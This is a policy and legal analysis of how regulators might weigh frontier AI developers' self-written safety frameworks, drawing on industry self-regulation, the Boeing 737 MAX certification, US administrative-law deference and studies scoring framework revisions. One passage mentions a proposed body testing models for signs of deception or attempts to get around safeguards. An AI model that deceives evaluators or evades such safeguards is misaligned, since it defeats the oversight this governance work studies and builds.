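A heavy polluter had reasons to join even if it planned to change nothing. Membership made companies look alike to outsiders, and after an accident a member could say that it had followed accepted practice. A negligent AI developer could use its framework in the same way. Lenox (2004) also notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to the others.

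The industry later tightened the programme. Its spokesman told The Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new, mandatory security programme included third-party verification. Those changes make the study a poor guide to Responsible Care today, but they also concede part of its criticism. King has since said that the research helped bring about the improvement, citing a federal report, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

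Nuclear power is a more encouraging case. American operators' own association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, assesses its members' plants. It twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose 1994 study King and Lenox cite, judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". His evidence is a detailed history of one industry without a comparison group, and that industry had few companies and little of the competition that tempts companies to skimp on safety.

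### When companies keep their promises to police themselves

Some of the best evidence for trusting companies comes from an EPA programme that began in 1995. A company that looks for its own violations, reports them promptly and fixes them can avoid most of the penalty. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) compared facilities that had reported themselves with others that had not. The facilities that had reported themselves went on to comply better and pollute less. Regulators inspected them less often, which the results suggest was a sensible use of inspectors' time.

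An earlier paper by the same researchers, quoted in Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), found that facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. But the evidence was strong only for facilities with clean records, and the researchers found no such improvement among those with more troubled histories.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, comparing those that had committed to self-policing under different kinds of pressure. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, or if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow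 through.

Those first two findings are compatible, because a company can expect regular inspections without facing a specific threat. One that volunteers under those conditions probably has its own reason to comply, while one that makes a promise in order to escape punishment may lose interest once the danger has passed. If that pattern holds for AI, promises that developers made mainly to head off legislation deserve less trust than those they made when no law was expected. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

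The main weakness of all this research is that the facilities chose whether to take part. Managers who volunteer to report violations may already be planning to clean up, in which case the programme identified good companies without making them better. That would still help a regulator decide where to send inspectors, but it would not justify expecting the same results from a company legally required to write a plan. A fall in recorded violations is also hard to interpret when inspectors visit less often. The decline in toxic releases is better evidence, although regulators learn about releases largely from the companies themselves.

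### Requiring companies to write their own plans

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) makes the case for regulating through firms' own plans. A government can tell companies what equipment or methods to use, or it can set a result and let them decide how to reach it. It can also require each company to study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and follow that plan.

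Rules that specify equipment work best when companies are alike, because one solution suits them all. Rules that specify results need a regulator who can measure those results at reasonable cost. Coglianese and Lazer argue that requiring companies to make their own plans is most useful when the companies differ widely and the results are hard to measure. Food safety is one of their examples. A cannery and an oyster packer face different dangers, and an inspector can't test every can and oyster, so the regulator requires each company to identify and control the points where contamination could enter.

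Frontier AI fits this description well. Developers build different models for different uses, the methods change quickly, and nobody can directly measure the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. This is a serious argument for SB 53's approach, and it doesn't depend on developers being unusually public-spirited.

But plans are attractive when a regulator can't measure the result, and that also makes it hard to tell a good plan from a bad one that looks thorough. Coglianese and Lazer recognise that companies may plan only for what serves them, so the regulator still has to enforce the requirement.

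There is some evidence that compulsory planning can work. Fourteen American states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals during the 1990s. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Bennear (2007) used data on about 31,000 plants to compare those in the 14 states with those elsewhere. Plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases more, though the benefit seemed to fade after several years. States that pass such laws may differ from other states in ways that also reduce pollution, and the plants reported their own figures.

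### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had far more power over Boeing than California has over AI developers, since no airliner could carry passengers until the agency had certified its design. But the FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the certification work on its behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX, roughly 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to the unit that did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

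The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose back down. The company had a commercial reason to play down the change, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to move to the new model. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found that Boeing staff worried in 2013 that calling MCAS a new function could lead to more certification work and more training.

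Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of an existing system that would rarely operate. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reports in *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (2020) that the FAA then concentrated on features it considered riskier, including the engines and landing gear. The FAA at first delegated about a third of the certification plans to Boeing, but by late 2016 it had delegated roughly nine in ten. The delegated work came to include the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

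In 2016, after flight tests had begun, Boeing changed its MCAS software so that it could move the horizontal tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and could do so at low speed. A faulty reading from a single sensor could activate it repeatedly. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. The training officials had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual while they still believed that it would activate only in rare conditions.

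The FAA also didn't know that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and described the outcome as catastrophic. According to the House committee, some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this result but didn't report it to the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

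Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA's certification engineers did not review MCAS in detail until after that accident. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing another 157. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

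Delegation was only part of the problem. The FAA had some of the information but did not pass it to the right people. After the first crash, its own analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix, yet the agency let the MAX keep flying. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The agency's more specific mistake was choosing what to examine based on Boeing's own description, so Boeing helped persuade it not to look closely at MCAS by describing the system as a minor change.

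Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot.
- The FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the related safety findings.
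- The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf and give them advisers within the agency.
- Managers may not interfere with those employees' work, and the law protects employees who report safety problems.

These changes address much of what went wrong, but it is too early to say how well they work, because certifying an airliner takes years. The panel blowout on an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024 doesn't show whether they work, since the failure was in assembly, not design approval. The FAA has also become more willing to take back work it had delegated. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, and it returned part of that job only in September 2025, with the FAA and Boeing issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

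### What the better results had in common

Outcomes were better when someone outside the company inspected its work, could impose a real penalty, and had enough information to know when to do so.

| Case | Outside inspection | Available penalty | Access to information | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-discrimination procedures | Judges, often without looking behind the procedure | Losing the lawsuit | Mostly in the employer's hands | Employers won more often when judges relied on procedures uncritically |
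| Responsible Care in the 1990s | None required | Expulsion, never used | Public data on emissions | No sign that members improved faster |
| Nuclear operators' institute | The institute, with a federal regulator behind it | Shutdown | Plant assessments | Successful, in Rees's judgment |
| EPA self-policing | Government inspectors | Ordinary enforcement | Inspection and emissions records | Improvement, mainly at facilities with clean records |
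| Boeing 737 MAX | The FAA, for the work it kept | Refusing certification | Largely what Boeing disclosed | Two crashes and 346 deaths |

None of the three conditions was enough by itself. The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX, but the engineers who needed to know about the stronger version of MCAS were unaware of it. Anyone could look up a chemical company's emissions, but the industry's trade association never expelled a member for polluting. Five cases from such different fields can't establish how much each condition contributes, and researchers tend to study programmes that are already famous for succeeding or failing.

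Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, and an accident at one could damage them all. But AI developers compete much harder than electricity companies did, and they don't need a license from an American regulator for their models. Their frameworks look more like the Responsible Care codes, since the frameworks mostly describe procedures and let each company choose its own thresholds. SB 53 does add a penalty that Responsible Care lacked.

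Performance is much harder to measure in AI than in any of these industries. The EPA, for example, could count pounds of arsenic. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure because accidents were too rare to be a good indicator of a company's performance. AI catastrophes are also too rare, so a developer that has never caused one may be careful or just lucky. Regulators also can't sort developers by their compliance records as confidently as the EPA could sort companies, because outside reviews of how developers have followed their frameworks cover only a few years.

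An AI release can also move much faster than an aircraft certification. Certifying the MAX took about five years, and the FAA still missed a change that Boeing made near the end. OpenAI released Astra less than a month after the first warning. A developer can retrain a model or alter its safeguards after the main safety tests, much as Boeing strengthened MCAS after the FAA had decided how closely to examine it. A regulator that relies on early test results therefore needs to hear about later changes, including those the developer considers minor.

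In most of these cases, the danger was that a company would do too little for safety. None of the studies measured how often companies use safety rules to shut out competitors, so they are little help in deciding how far to trust a restriction on access. The discrimination cases are the most relevant because they depended on the employer's motive, and judges relied most on an employer's procedures when its motive was hardest to see. A regulator who has only a published framework is in a similar position. The regulator should place little trust in the developer at first just because it has a framework, and more once outsiders can inspect the tests and penalise a broken promise.

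## Setting the degree of deference with administrative law

A regulator who plans to trust a developer a little at first and more later must decide how much to trust it and on what grounds. American judges face a similar question when someone challenges a federal agency's decision. The agency's staff usually know far more than the judge about subjects such as fisheries or car crashes, but they may have been careless or may be defending a decision they regret. Over the past eighty years, courts have developed rules about when an agency's judgment deserves weight. These rules don't cover the judgments of private companies, so a regulator can use them only by analogy.

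### The end of Chevron and the return of Skidmore

From 1984 to 2024, courts reviewed an agency's reading of a statute using the two-step test from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. A court first asked whether Congress had clearly settled the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if the judges thought another reading was better. In *Chevron*, the Clean Air Act regulated each "stationary source" of pollution, and the EPA let states treat a whole plant as one source. A factory could install a dirtier boiler without a new permit, as long as the plant's total emissions didn't rise. The Court accepted that reading because Congress had not addressed the point.

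The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended this rule. The majority held that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, requires judges to decide questions of law for themselves. A court may no longer accept an agency's reading of a statute just because the statute is unclear.

Courts still review an agency's factual findings and policy choices leniently. They also respect the discretion that a statute gives an agency, for example by requiring it to set "reasonable" limits. The distinction between law and fact is useful for AI too. A developer may know best whether its model can break out of a hardened browser, which is a question of fact. But its opinion deserves no special weight on whether a revised framework contains a "material modification" under California's SB 53, because that is a question of law.

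*Loper Bright* left in place an older and weaker kind of deference, from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). Workers at a Texas meatpacking plant wanted overtime pay for the nights they spent on call in case of fire. The official in charge of the federal wage law had published his view of when waiting counts as work. The Court said his view did not bind judges but could carry weight, depending on how thoroughly he had considered the question, how valid his reasoning was, how consistent the view was with earlier and later statements, and anything else that gave it "power to persuade, if lacking power to control".

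Justice Antonin Scalia later called this approach "an empty truism", since any sensible judge listens to a well-argued expert. For a regulator who has to be persuaded anyway, the benefit of deference is mostly practical. A regulator who cannot judge a browser exploit can still check whether the developer tested the final version of the model, reported the tests that went badly, and held its previous model to the same standard. Those checks give some reason to trust a conclusion that the regulator lacks the resources to reproduce.

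### When the author interprets its own rules

Developers often have to explain what their own frameworks mean, as OpenAI did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and agencies do the same with their regulations. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a Vietnam veteran's claim for disability benefits depended on what the Department of Veterans Affairs meant by "relevant" records. Although Justice Elena Kagan wrote, "Want to know what a rule means? Ask its author," the Supreme Court limited how far judges may rely on an agency's interpretation of its own rule.

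A court must first try to settle what an agency's rule means from its text, structure, history and purpose. If only one reasonable reading remains, the agency's preference is irrelevant. If the rule is genuinely ambiguous, the court may defer to the agency's reading only if it is reasonable, is the agency's official position, draws on the agency's expertise and reflects its "fair and considered judgment". A speech by a mid-level official does not count as an official position. Courts should not defer to a "convenient litigating position", an after-the-fact justification, or a new reading that unfairly surprises people bound by the rule.

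Suppose a developer's framework promises outside testing "before deployment", but the company gives forty business partners access to a new model before any outside testing. When a journalist asks about this, a spokesperson says "deployment" means release to the general public. A regulator who followed *Kisor* would first read the rest of the framework. If another section describes partner access as "limited deployment", the company has broken its promise. If the text really could mean either, the regulator would ask when the company adopted its reading. The regulator would give some weight to a memo the safety team wrote while planning the launch, but almost none to a statement the press office drafted after the journalist called.

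Scalia worried that this kind of deference would encourage agencies to write vague rules and decide later what they meant. Kagan answered, in a part of her opinion that only three other justices joined, that there was hardly any evidence of agencies doing this. The worry is more serious for AI developers, because SB 53 already makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. If regulators also let developers decide what their vague promises mean, developers would have even less reason to write precise ones. Courts often read an unclear insurance policy against the insurer that drafted it, and a regulator with enough discretion could read unclear safety promises against the developer.

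### Good reasons and acknowledged changes

Courts also expect an agency to explain its choices. In 1977 the federal government ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts. Four years later, the road safety agency withdrew the order before it took effect, because carmakers planned to use belts that drivers could detach. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court found the withdrawal arbitrary. An agency has to examine the relevant evidence and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. The agency had a reason to stop relying on detachable belts, but it had not considered requiring airbags.

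A developer could make the same mistake. Suppose it drops an automated test because the test doesn't reliably detect whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. That explains why it dropped the test, but not why it didn't replace it with trials by human experts. Similarly, if a few customers misuse a model and the developer cuts off a whole class of customers, the regulator should ask whether the developer considered vetting them individually.

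Under *State Farm*, judges decide whether an agency's reason is good enough, and they normally assume that it is genuine. However, the Supreme Court rejected an agency's reason as contrived in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019).

An agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons for the new policy. It need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one, but it must explain itself more fully if the change contradicts its earlier factual findings or if people have seriously relied on the old policy. For years, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did not punish broadcasters for a single stray expletive. It then reversed that policy and applied the new one to two awards shows on Fox. The Supreme Court set out these rules when it upheld the change by five votes to four in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009).

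Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause would pass the first part of this test, because the company defended the change in public. The part about reliance is harder to pass, because employees may have joined Anthropic because of that promise and legislators may have seen less need for a binding rule. Anthropic also needs to give a factual explanation for its argument that some promises make sense only if competitors match them. It already had competitors when it issued its first policy in 2023, so a regulator could reasonably ask what it had learned about them since.

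The table turns the courts' factors into questions that a regulator could put to a developer.

| Factor | Question about the framework or a decision under it | Document that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness (*Skidmore*) | Did the tests cover every risk that the framework names, and did the testers try hard to bring out the model's full abilities? | The complete test report, including failed and abandoned tests |
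| Valid reasoning (*Skidmore*) | Do the results support the conclusion that the safeguards are sufficient? | The risk report for that model |
| Consistency (*Skidmore*) | Did the developer hold earlier models to the same standard? | Earlier frameworks and model reports |
| Official position (*Kisor*) | Did the person or committee that the framework puts in charge make the decision? | The signed release decision |
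| Expertise (*Kisor*) | Is the point technical, and did qualified people decide it? | The internal safety group's recommendation, with its members' qualifications |
| Considered judgment (*Kisor*) | Did the developer hold this view before anyone challenged it? | Dated memos and minutes |
| Relevant evidence and a rational link (*State Farm*) | Did the developer deal with contrary results and obvious alternatives? | The paper that set out the options for the decision-maker |
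| Acknowledged change (*Fox*) | Did the developer admit that it was changing position, and explain why? | The published justification, read beside the old version |

A report can be thorough, consistent and signed by the right person and still deserve little weight if its conclusion doesn't follow from its results, because courts don't simply add these factors up. Several of the documents are internal. If a developer won't provide them, the regulator can't assume they would have supported the developer's judgment, and should give that judgment less weight.

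### Why a company deserves less deference than an agency

Courts defer to agencies for reasons besides expertise. In *Kisor*, the Supreme Court relied on a presumption that when Congress gives an agency power to make rules, it also wants the agency to interpret them. Kagan added, again for only four justices, that agencies answer to the president, who answers to the public. Neither reason applies to an AI developer. SB 53 requires it to describe its approach to catastrophic risk, but no legislature has given it authority to decide how much of that risk the public should bear, and voters can't remove its managers, even indirectly.

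This changes which judgments deserve deference. Kagan gave the example of airport security officials deciding whether olive tapenade counts as a liquid or gel. The answer depends on why the rule exists and what a ban would achieve, so the decision is partly a policy choice, which she treated as a strong reason to leave it to the agency. With a company, the case for deference is weakest on policy choices. OpenAI can explain better than anyone how it tested Astra's resistance to trickery and which requests got past the safeguards, but it has no special claim to decide that a 91.5% refusal rate is high enough.

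A developer has real expertise on competitive effects because it knows its market well, but it also has a strong incentive to slant its assessment. The regulator should therefore ask competitors when a developer claims that a restriction on access will barely affect them.

Even on technical facts, courts are lenient partly because of agencies' procedures. An agency that makes a rule usually has to publish a proposal, take comments from people who disagree, and compile a record that a challenger can use in court. A developer decides what to write down and, subject to laws such as SB 53, what to publish. A regulator should therefore obtain a comparable record, with the raw results and any internal dissent, before reviewing a developer's factual findings leniently.

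The regulator will also have to defend its own decision. A federal agency that simply adopted a developer's conclusion could lose under *State Farm*, because the court would want the agency's own reasons. An agency that defers can avoid rerunning every test, but it still has to explain why it found the developer's tests good enough.

### What public supervision has to add

Government supervision can give a company some of the authority it lacks. American legislatures have often given public work to private bodies, so courts have had to decide how much supervision is enough.

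In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal, in agreement with miners' representatives, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave some companies power over competitors whose interests often conflicted with theirs. Congress then passed a law under which private boards proposed coal prices and a government commission could approve, change or reject them. The Court upheld that law in 1940.

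A private company also helps run the fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. It estimates how much money the fund will need, and the FCC uses the estimates to set what telecommunications companies pay. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld this arrangement 6–3. According to Oyez, a website about the Court's cases, the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget, can revise its figures and makes the final decision. That satisfies the Constitution, but the power to revise figures protects the public only if someone at the agency can notice when they are wrong.

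The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by the brokerage industry, has more power. It writes rules for stockbrokers and punishes those who break them. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and can add to its rules or delete them. A broker can appeal a punishment to the SEC and then to a federal court.

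Appeals may come too late, however. FINRA tried to expel the brokerage firm Alpine Securities through an expedited process, which could have put the firm out of business before the SEC reviewed the case. In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. The ruling was preliminary, and *Piecing Alpine Together*, an analysis by the law firm Carlton Fields, describes the possible constitutional problem as confined to "one narrow set of circumstances". The case still suggests a sensible rule for AI. A public official should review a private body's decision before it takes effect if the effects can't be undone. Such decisions could include blocking a small developer's only product or approving the release of model weights.

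The case most relevant to exclusion is *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Practising dentists held most of the seats on the state's dental board. Dentists had complained about non-dentists who whitened teeth. Most of the complaints were about low prices, and few mentioned harm to patients. The board then sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. When the FTC accused the board of breaking antitrust law, the board claimed the immunity that states have.

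The Supreme Court held that if active members of a market control a state board, the board gets this immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must actually review both the substance and the procedure of the board's decisions, must have the power to veto or modify them, and cannot compete in the same market. These conditions come from the law on state immunity and do not automatically apply to a federal body, but they are a good minimum for any arrangement in which AI companies help decide what their competitors may sell.

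### Hassabis's proposal for a FINRA-like body

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed Anthropic's newest models under export controls days after their launch. Anthropic had to disable them and spent about two and a half weeks negotiating their return, with no established procedure to follow. The following month, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a permanent alternative in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He calls for an American standards body like FINRA, which industry would mostly fund and the federal government would oversee.

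The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "frontier-class", whether it was American or foreign, open or closed. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, these models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. The body might also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

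Most board members of Demis Hassabis's proposed AI watchdog would be independent, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI quickly welcomed the plan, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency that could itself block unsafe models. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

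The plan would improve on letting each developer choose its own tests and grade its own results. Hassabis wants the body to eventually write tests that developers haven't seen, so that they can't tune their models to pass. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, doubts that a voluntary scheme would achieve much. He argues that without penalties the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard", in remarks reported by the news site TechCentral.

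The mandatory stage raises harder legal problems, because the body would control who could sell in the United States. Hassabis does not name the agency that would supervise the body, and his proposal does not give rejected developers a right of appeal. If no official could overrule it, the body would have much the same defect as the coal scheme of 1935. It would also choose the benchmarks that determine which developers need its approval, and established companies could press for a threshold that suits them. Thomas would have the supervising agency set that threshold, and would let a developer appeal to the body's board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court.

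Developers of open-weight models have particular reason to worry, because companies with closed models would provide much of the money and could favour a requirement that only closed models can meet, such as being able to withdraw a model after release. Hassabis would give open-source representatives seats on the board, but the other members could outvote them. Thomas would have the government set the rules for open-weight models. That would keep competitors out of the decision, but it would also leave companies that deploy those models without a vote.

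A coordinated slowdown would need separate legal protection, since competitors who agree to restrict output usually risk an antitrust case, even if their purpose is good. Thomas proposes that Congress create an exception for safety coordination. Following the dental case, Congress could limit the exception to decisions that the supervising agency has reviewed and approved.

Finding a competent supervisor may be the hardest part. The White House proposal reportedly gives the job to the SEC, which has long supervised private regulators but can't evaluate a model for cyber or biological threats. Thomas would build a new supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models. But one of his main arguments for a private regulator is that it could pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress would not let an agency do. The supervisor might therefore understand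 the tests less well than the people it supervised, as happened at the FAA.

If the body were created, other regulators would have to decide how much weight to give its approval. Under *Skidmore*, they could give early results modest weight, because developers would have helped to design the tests. They could give later results more weight once the body had its own tests that developers had not seen and a record of failing models that deserved to fail. Approval would still be weak evidence that a developer had a good reason to restrict a competitor's access, because the tests would measure the model's abilities and safeguards, not whether the restriction was needed.

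## Reviewing the text of a framework and its revisions

A regulator can begin with the framework's text, which the developer cannot withhold because it is public. The text shows what the developer has promised and how much discretion it has kept, but not whether it ran its tests or why it chose them. Comparing the text with older versions shows whether the promises are getting stronger or weaker.

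### Marking up the document

The reviewer first lists every commitment. Many have an "if-then" form, in which the company promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats these as a key part of the frameworks. Other commitments, such as a promise of a yearly audit, apply whatever the model can do.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change, uses a rule that works well for making this list. A sentence counts if its subject is the company or someone who works there, and it states what they will, intend to or may do. A statement in the present tense, such as "we test every model before release", also counts, because readers will take it as a promise to keep doing it. Definitions, general remarks about risk and reports of past tests don't count. By this rule, OpenAI's first framework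 contained 41 commitments, and the version that Anthropic replaced in February 2026 contained 69.

For each commitment, the reviewer notes who must act, when, and what has to happen as a result. Naver, a South Korean internet company, wrote in 2024 that its goal was to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. An outsider with access to the company's records could check this using the evaluation dates and benchmark results.

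The reviewer then marks every point at which the company can decide the outcome for itself. The verb is the easiest sign. Zhu ranks "must", "will" and the present tense as strongest, followed by "intend" and "aim", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". A company can also keep discretion while using a strong verb, by promising to act on "severe" risks without defining "severe", or to develop a plan whose contents it has not decided.

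Suppose a framework reads: "If testing suggests heightened cyber risk, the safety team will review the model, and leadership may delay its release as appropriate." The safety team must review the model, but the sentence doesn't specify which test result triggers the review. Leadership has no duty to delay the release, so the company could release the model the same day it finishes the review. The company would break this promise only if its own staff thought the risk was heightened and nobody then reviewed the model.

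A framework can sensibly leave some decisions to the company's discretion, since nobody can specify in advance the right response to a new kind of attack. Where it does, the reviewer should look for a named decision-maker, a deadline and a duty to record reasons, so that an outsider can later check how the company used that discretion.

Finally, the reviewer compares the text with the previous version, starting from the list of old commitments, because someone who starts with the new text will notice additions but miss removals. The reviewer also has to search the company's other policies, since a missing commitment may have moved to one of them. The reviewer should also keep copies of each version. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced with altered text under the same version label, and although most of the changes were trivial, some were not.

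### How twelve frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. They did the work for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. The criteria come from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. Two researchers split the initial scoring, rating each criterion from 0% to 100% and giving firm commitments more credit than wording such as "we may consider". Two others reviewed every score.

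Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, so a low score partly reflects how young the field is. But they calculated that a company could reach 54% by copying the best existing provision among the twelve companies for each criterion. Sixteen of the 65 best scores came from companies outside the five leading developers. Those companies may have good ideas, or they may find it easy to make promises they will never have to act on because their models are weaker.

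The frameworks were especially weak on independent oversight. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive for risk in any detail, and only OpenAI and Naver gave a clear role to a board committee. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic did commit to an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under those terms, a reviewer could confirm that the right people signed the release decision without assessing whether the decision was sound.

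Many promises also became vague where they would burden the company most. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk was "material and unjustifiable". Google DeepMind had named three internal councils responsible for safety decisions, then replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", which makes it hard for a regulator to know whom to question.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the current texts suit internal use better than outside accountability. Flexible language lets a company's safety team change its methods as it learns. But an outsider needs to know in advance what the company will do in order to check later whether it did. SB 53 relies on frameworks for outside accountability.

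The scores have several weaknesses as a measure of safety. They reflect whether a process appears in the text, so a company gets credit for a capability threshold even if it set the threshold too high to catch anything. A company may also do more than it writes down, or less. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. They assessed Anthropic's policy as it stood in May 2025, so its score of 34% does not describe the current policy.

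### A broader rating of the same companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates companies as well as their documents. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Only four indicators deal with safety frameworks. The others include test results, harm that products have caused, whistleblower protection and positions on proposed laws. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators within each domain.

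Five companies appear in both exercises.

| Company | Framework text (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) | Overall company score, out of 4.3 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21% | C- | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 2.01 |
| xAI | 16% | D | 0.65 |

xAI shows how far a document can differ from the company behind it. Its text scored just below the median of the twelve, but the institute's experts gave the company a failing grade overall. Among their reasons were reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of others, including minors. A review of a framework for catastrophic risks would never find that. Meta's text scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind's because it described specific threats in more detail and used less discretionary wording,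 while Google DeepMind came out well ahead once the experts considered how the companies test their models and what they disclose.

The two exercises agree closely on frameworks, but they are not independent. The institute took its four framework indicators from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence, though its own experts did the grading. Those experts also saw later texts, including version 3 of Anthropic's policy. The framework grade also covers more than the text of a framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no framework but received a D-, partly for having safety teams. The SaferAI scores are more useful to a regulator deciding which clause to question, and the index is more useful for deciding which company to inspect first.

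### Changes that companies do not point out

Unlike the two ratings, Zhu set out to measure how openly companies revise their frameworks. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies and traced 710 commitments through them, counting a change as material if it altered at least one of six things: what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. The examples below come from Zhu and from Stelling and colleagues.

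| What changed | Example | What the company told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | In March 2025, Meta narrowed its framework so that it no longer covered models that only match the most capable ones | Nothing, and it kept the same version number |
| Trigger | In 2025, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research lost its example of doubling the pace of 2020–2024 | That it had "sharpened" its definitions |
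| Actor | In August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards | Nothing |
| Strength | In 2025, Google DeepMind changed "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary" for its safety arguments | At most a general mention |
| Disclosure | In August 2025, xAI changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately to "may notify" | Nothing |
| Consequence | In 2026, Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" | Exactly that, in its list of changes |

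Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn about each change. If the account made the change and its direction clear, Zhu called it announced. If the account mentioned only the general subject, the change was partly announced. If it mentioned neither, the change was silent. This gives two rates:

- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
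- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

In eight of the twelve pairs, the company had published some account of its revision. Those revisions contained 392 material changes, of which 64% were undisclosed by the strict standard and 30% by the lenient one. About a third of the changes were undisclosed only by the strict standard, because the company said that something in an area had changed but not what. Both rates exclude xAI's four revisions because xAI published no account of any of them.

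Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, Zhu counted 75% as weakenings, which include removing a commitment or moving it to another document. That figure leaves out 173 commitments that the companies added. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up just under half of all material changes. The 75% also includes some mixed changes, which Zhu counted as weakenings by rule. Without them, the share is still 70%.

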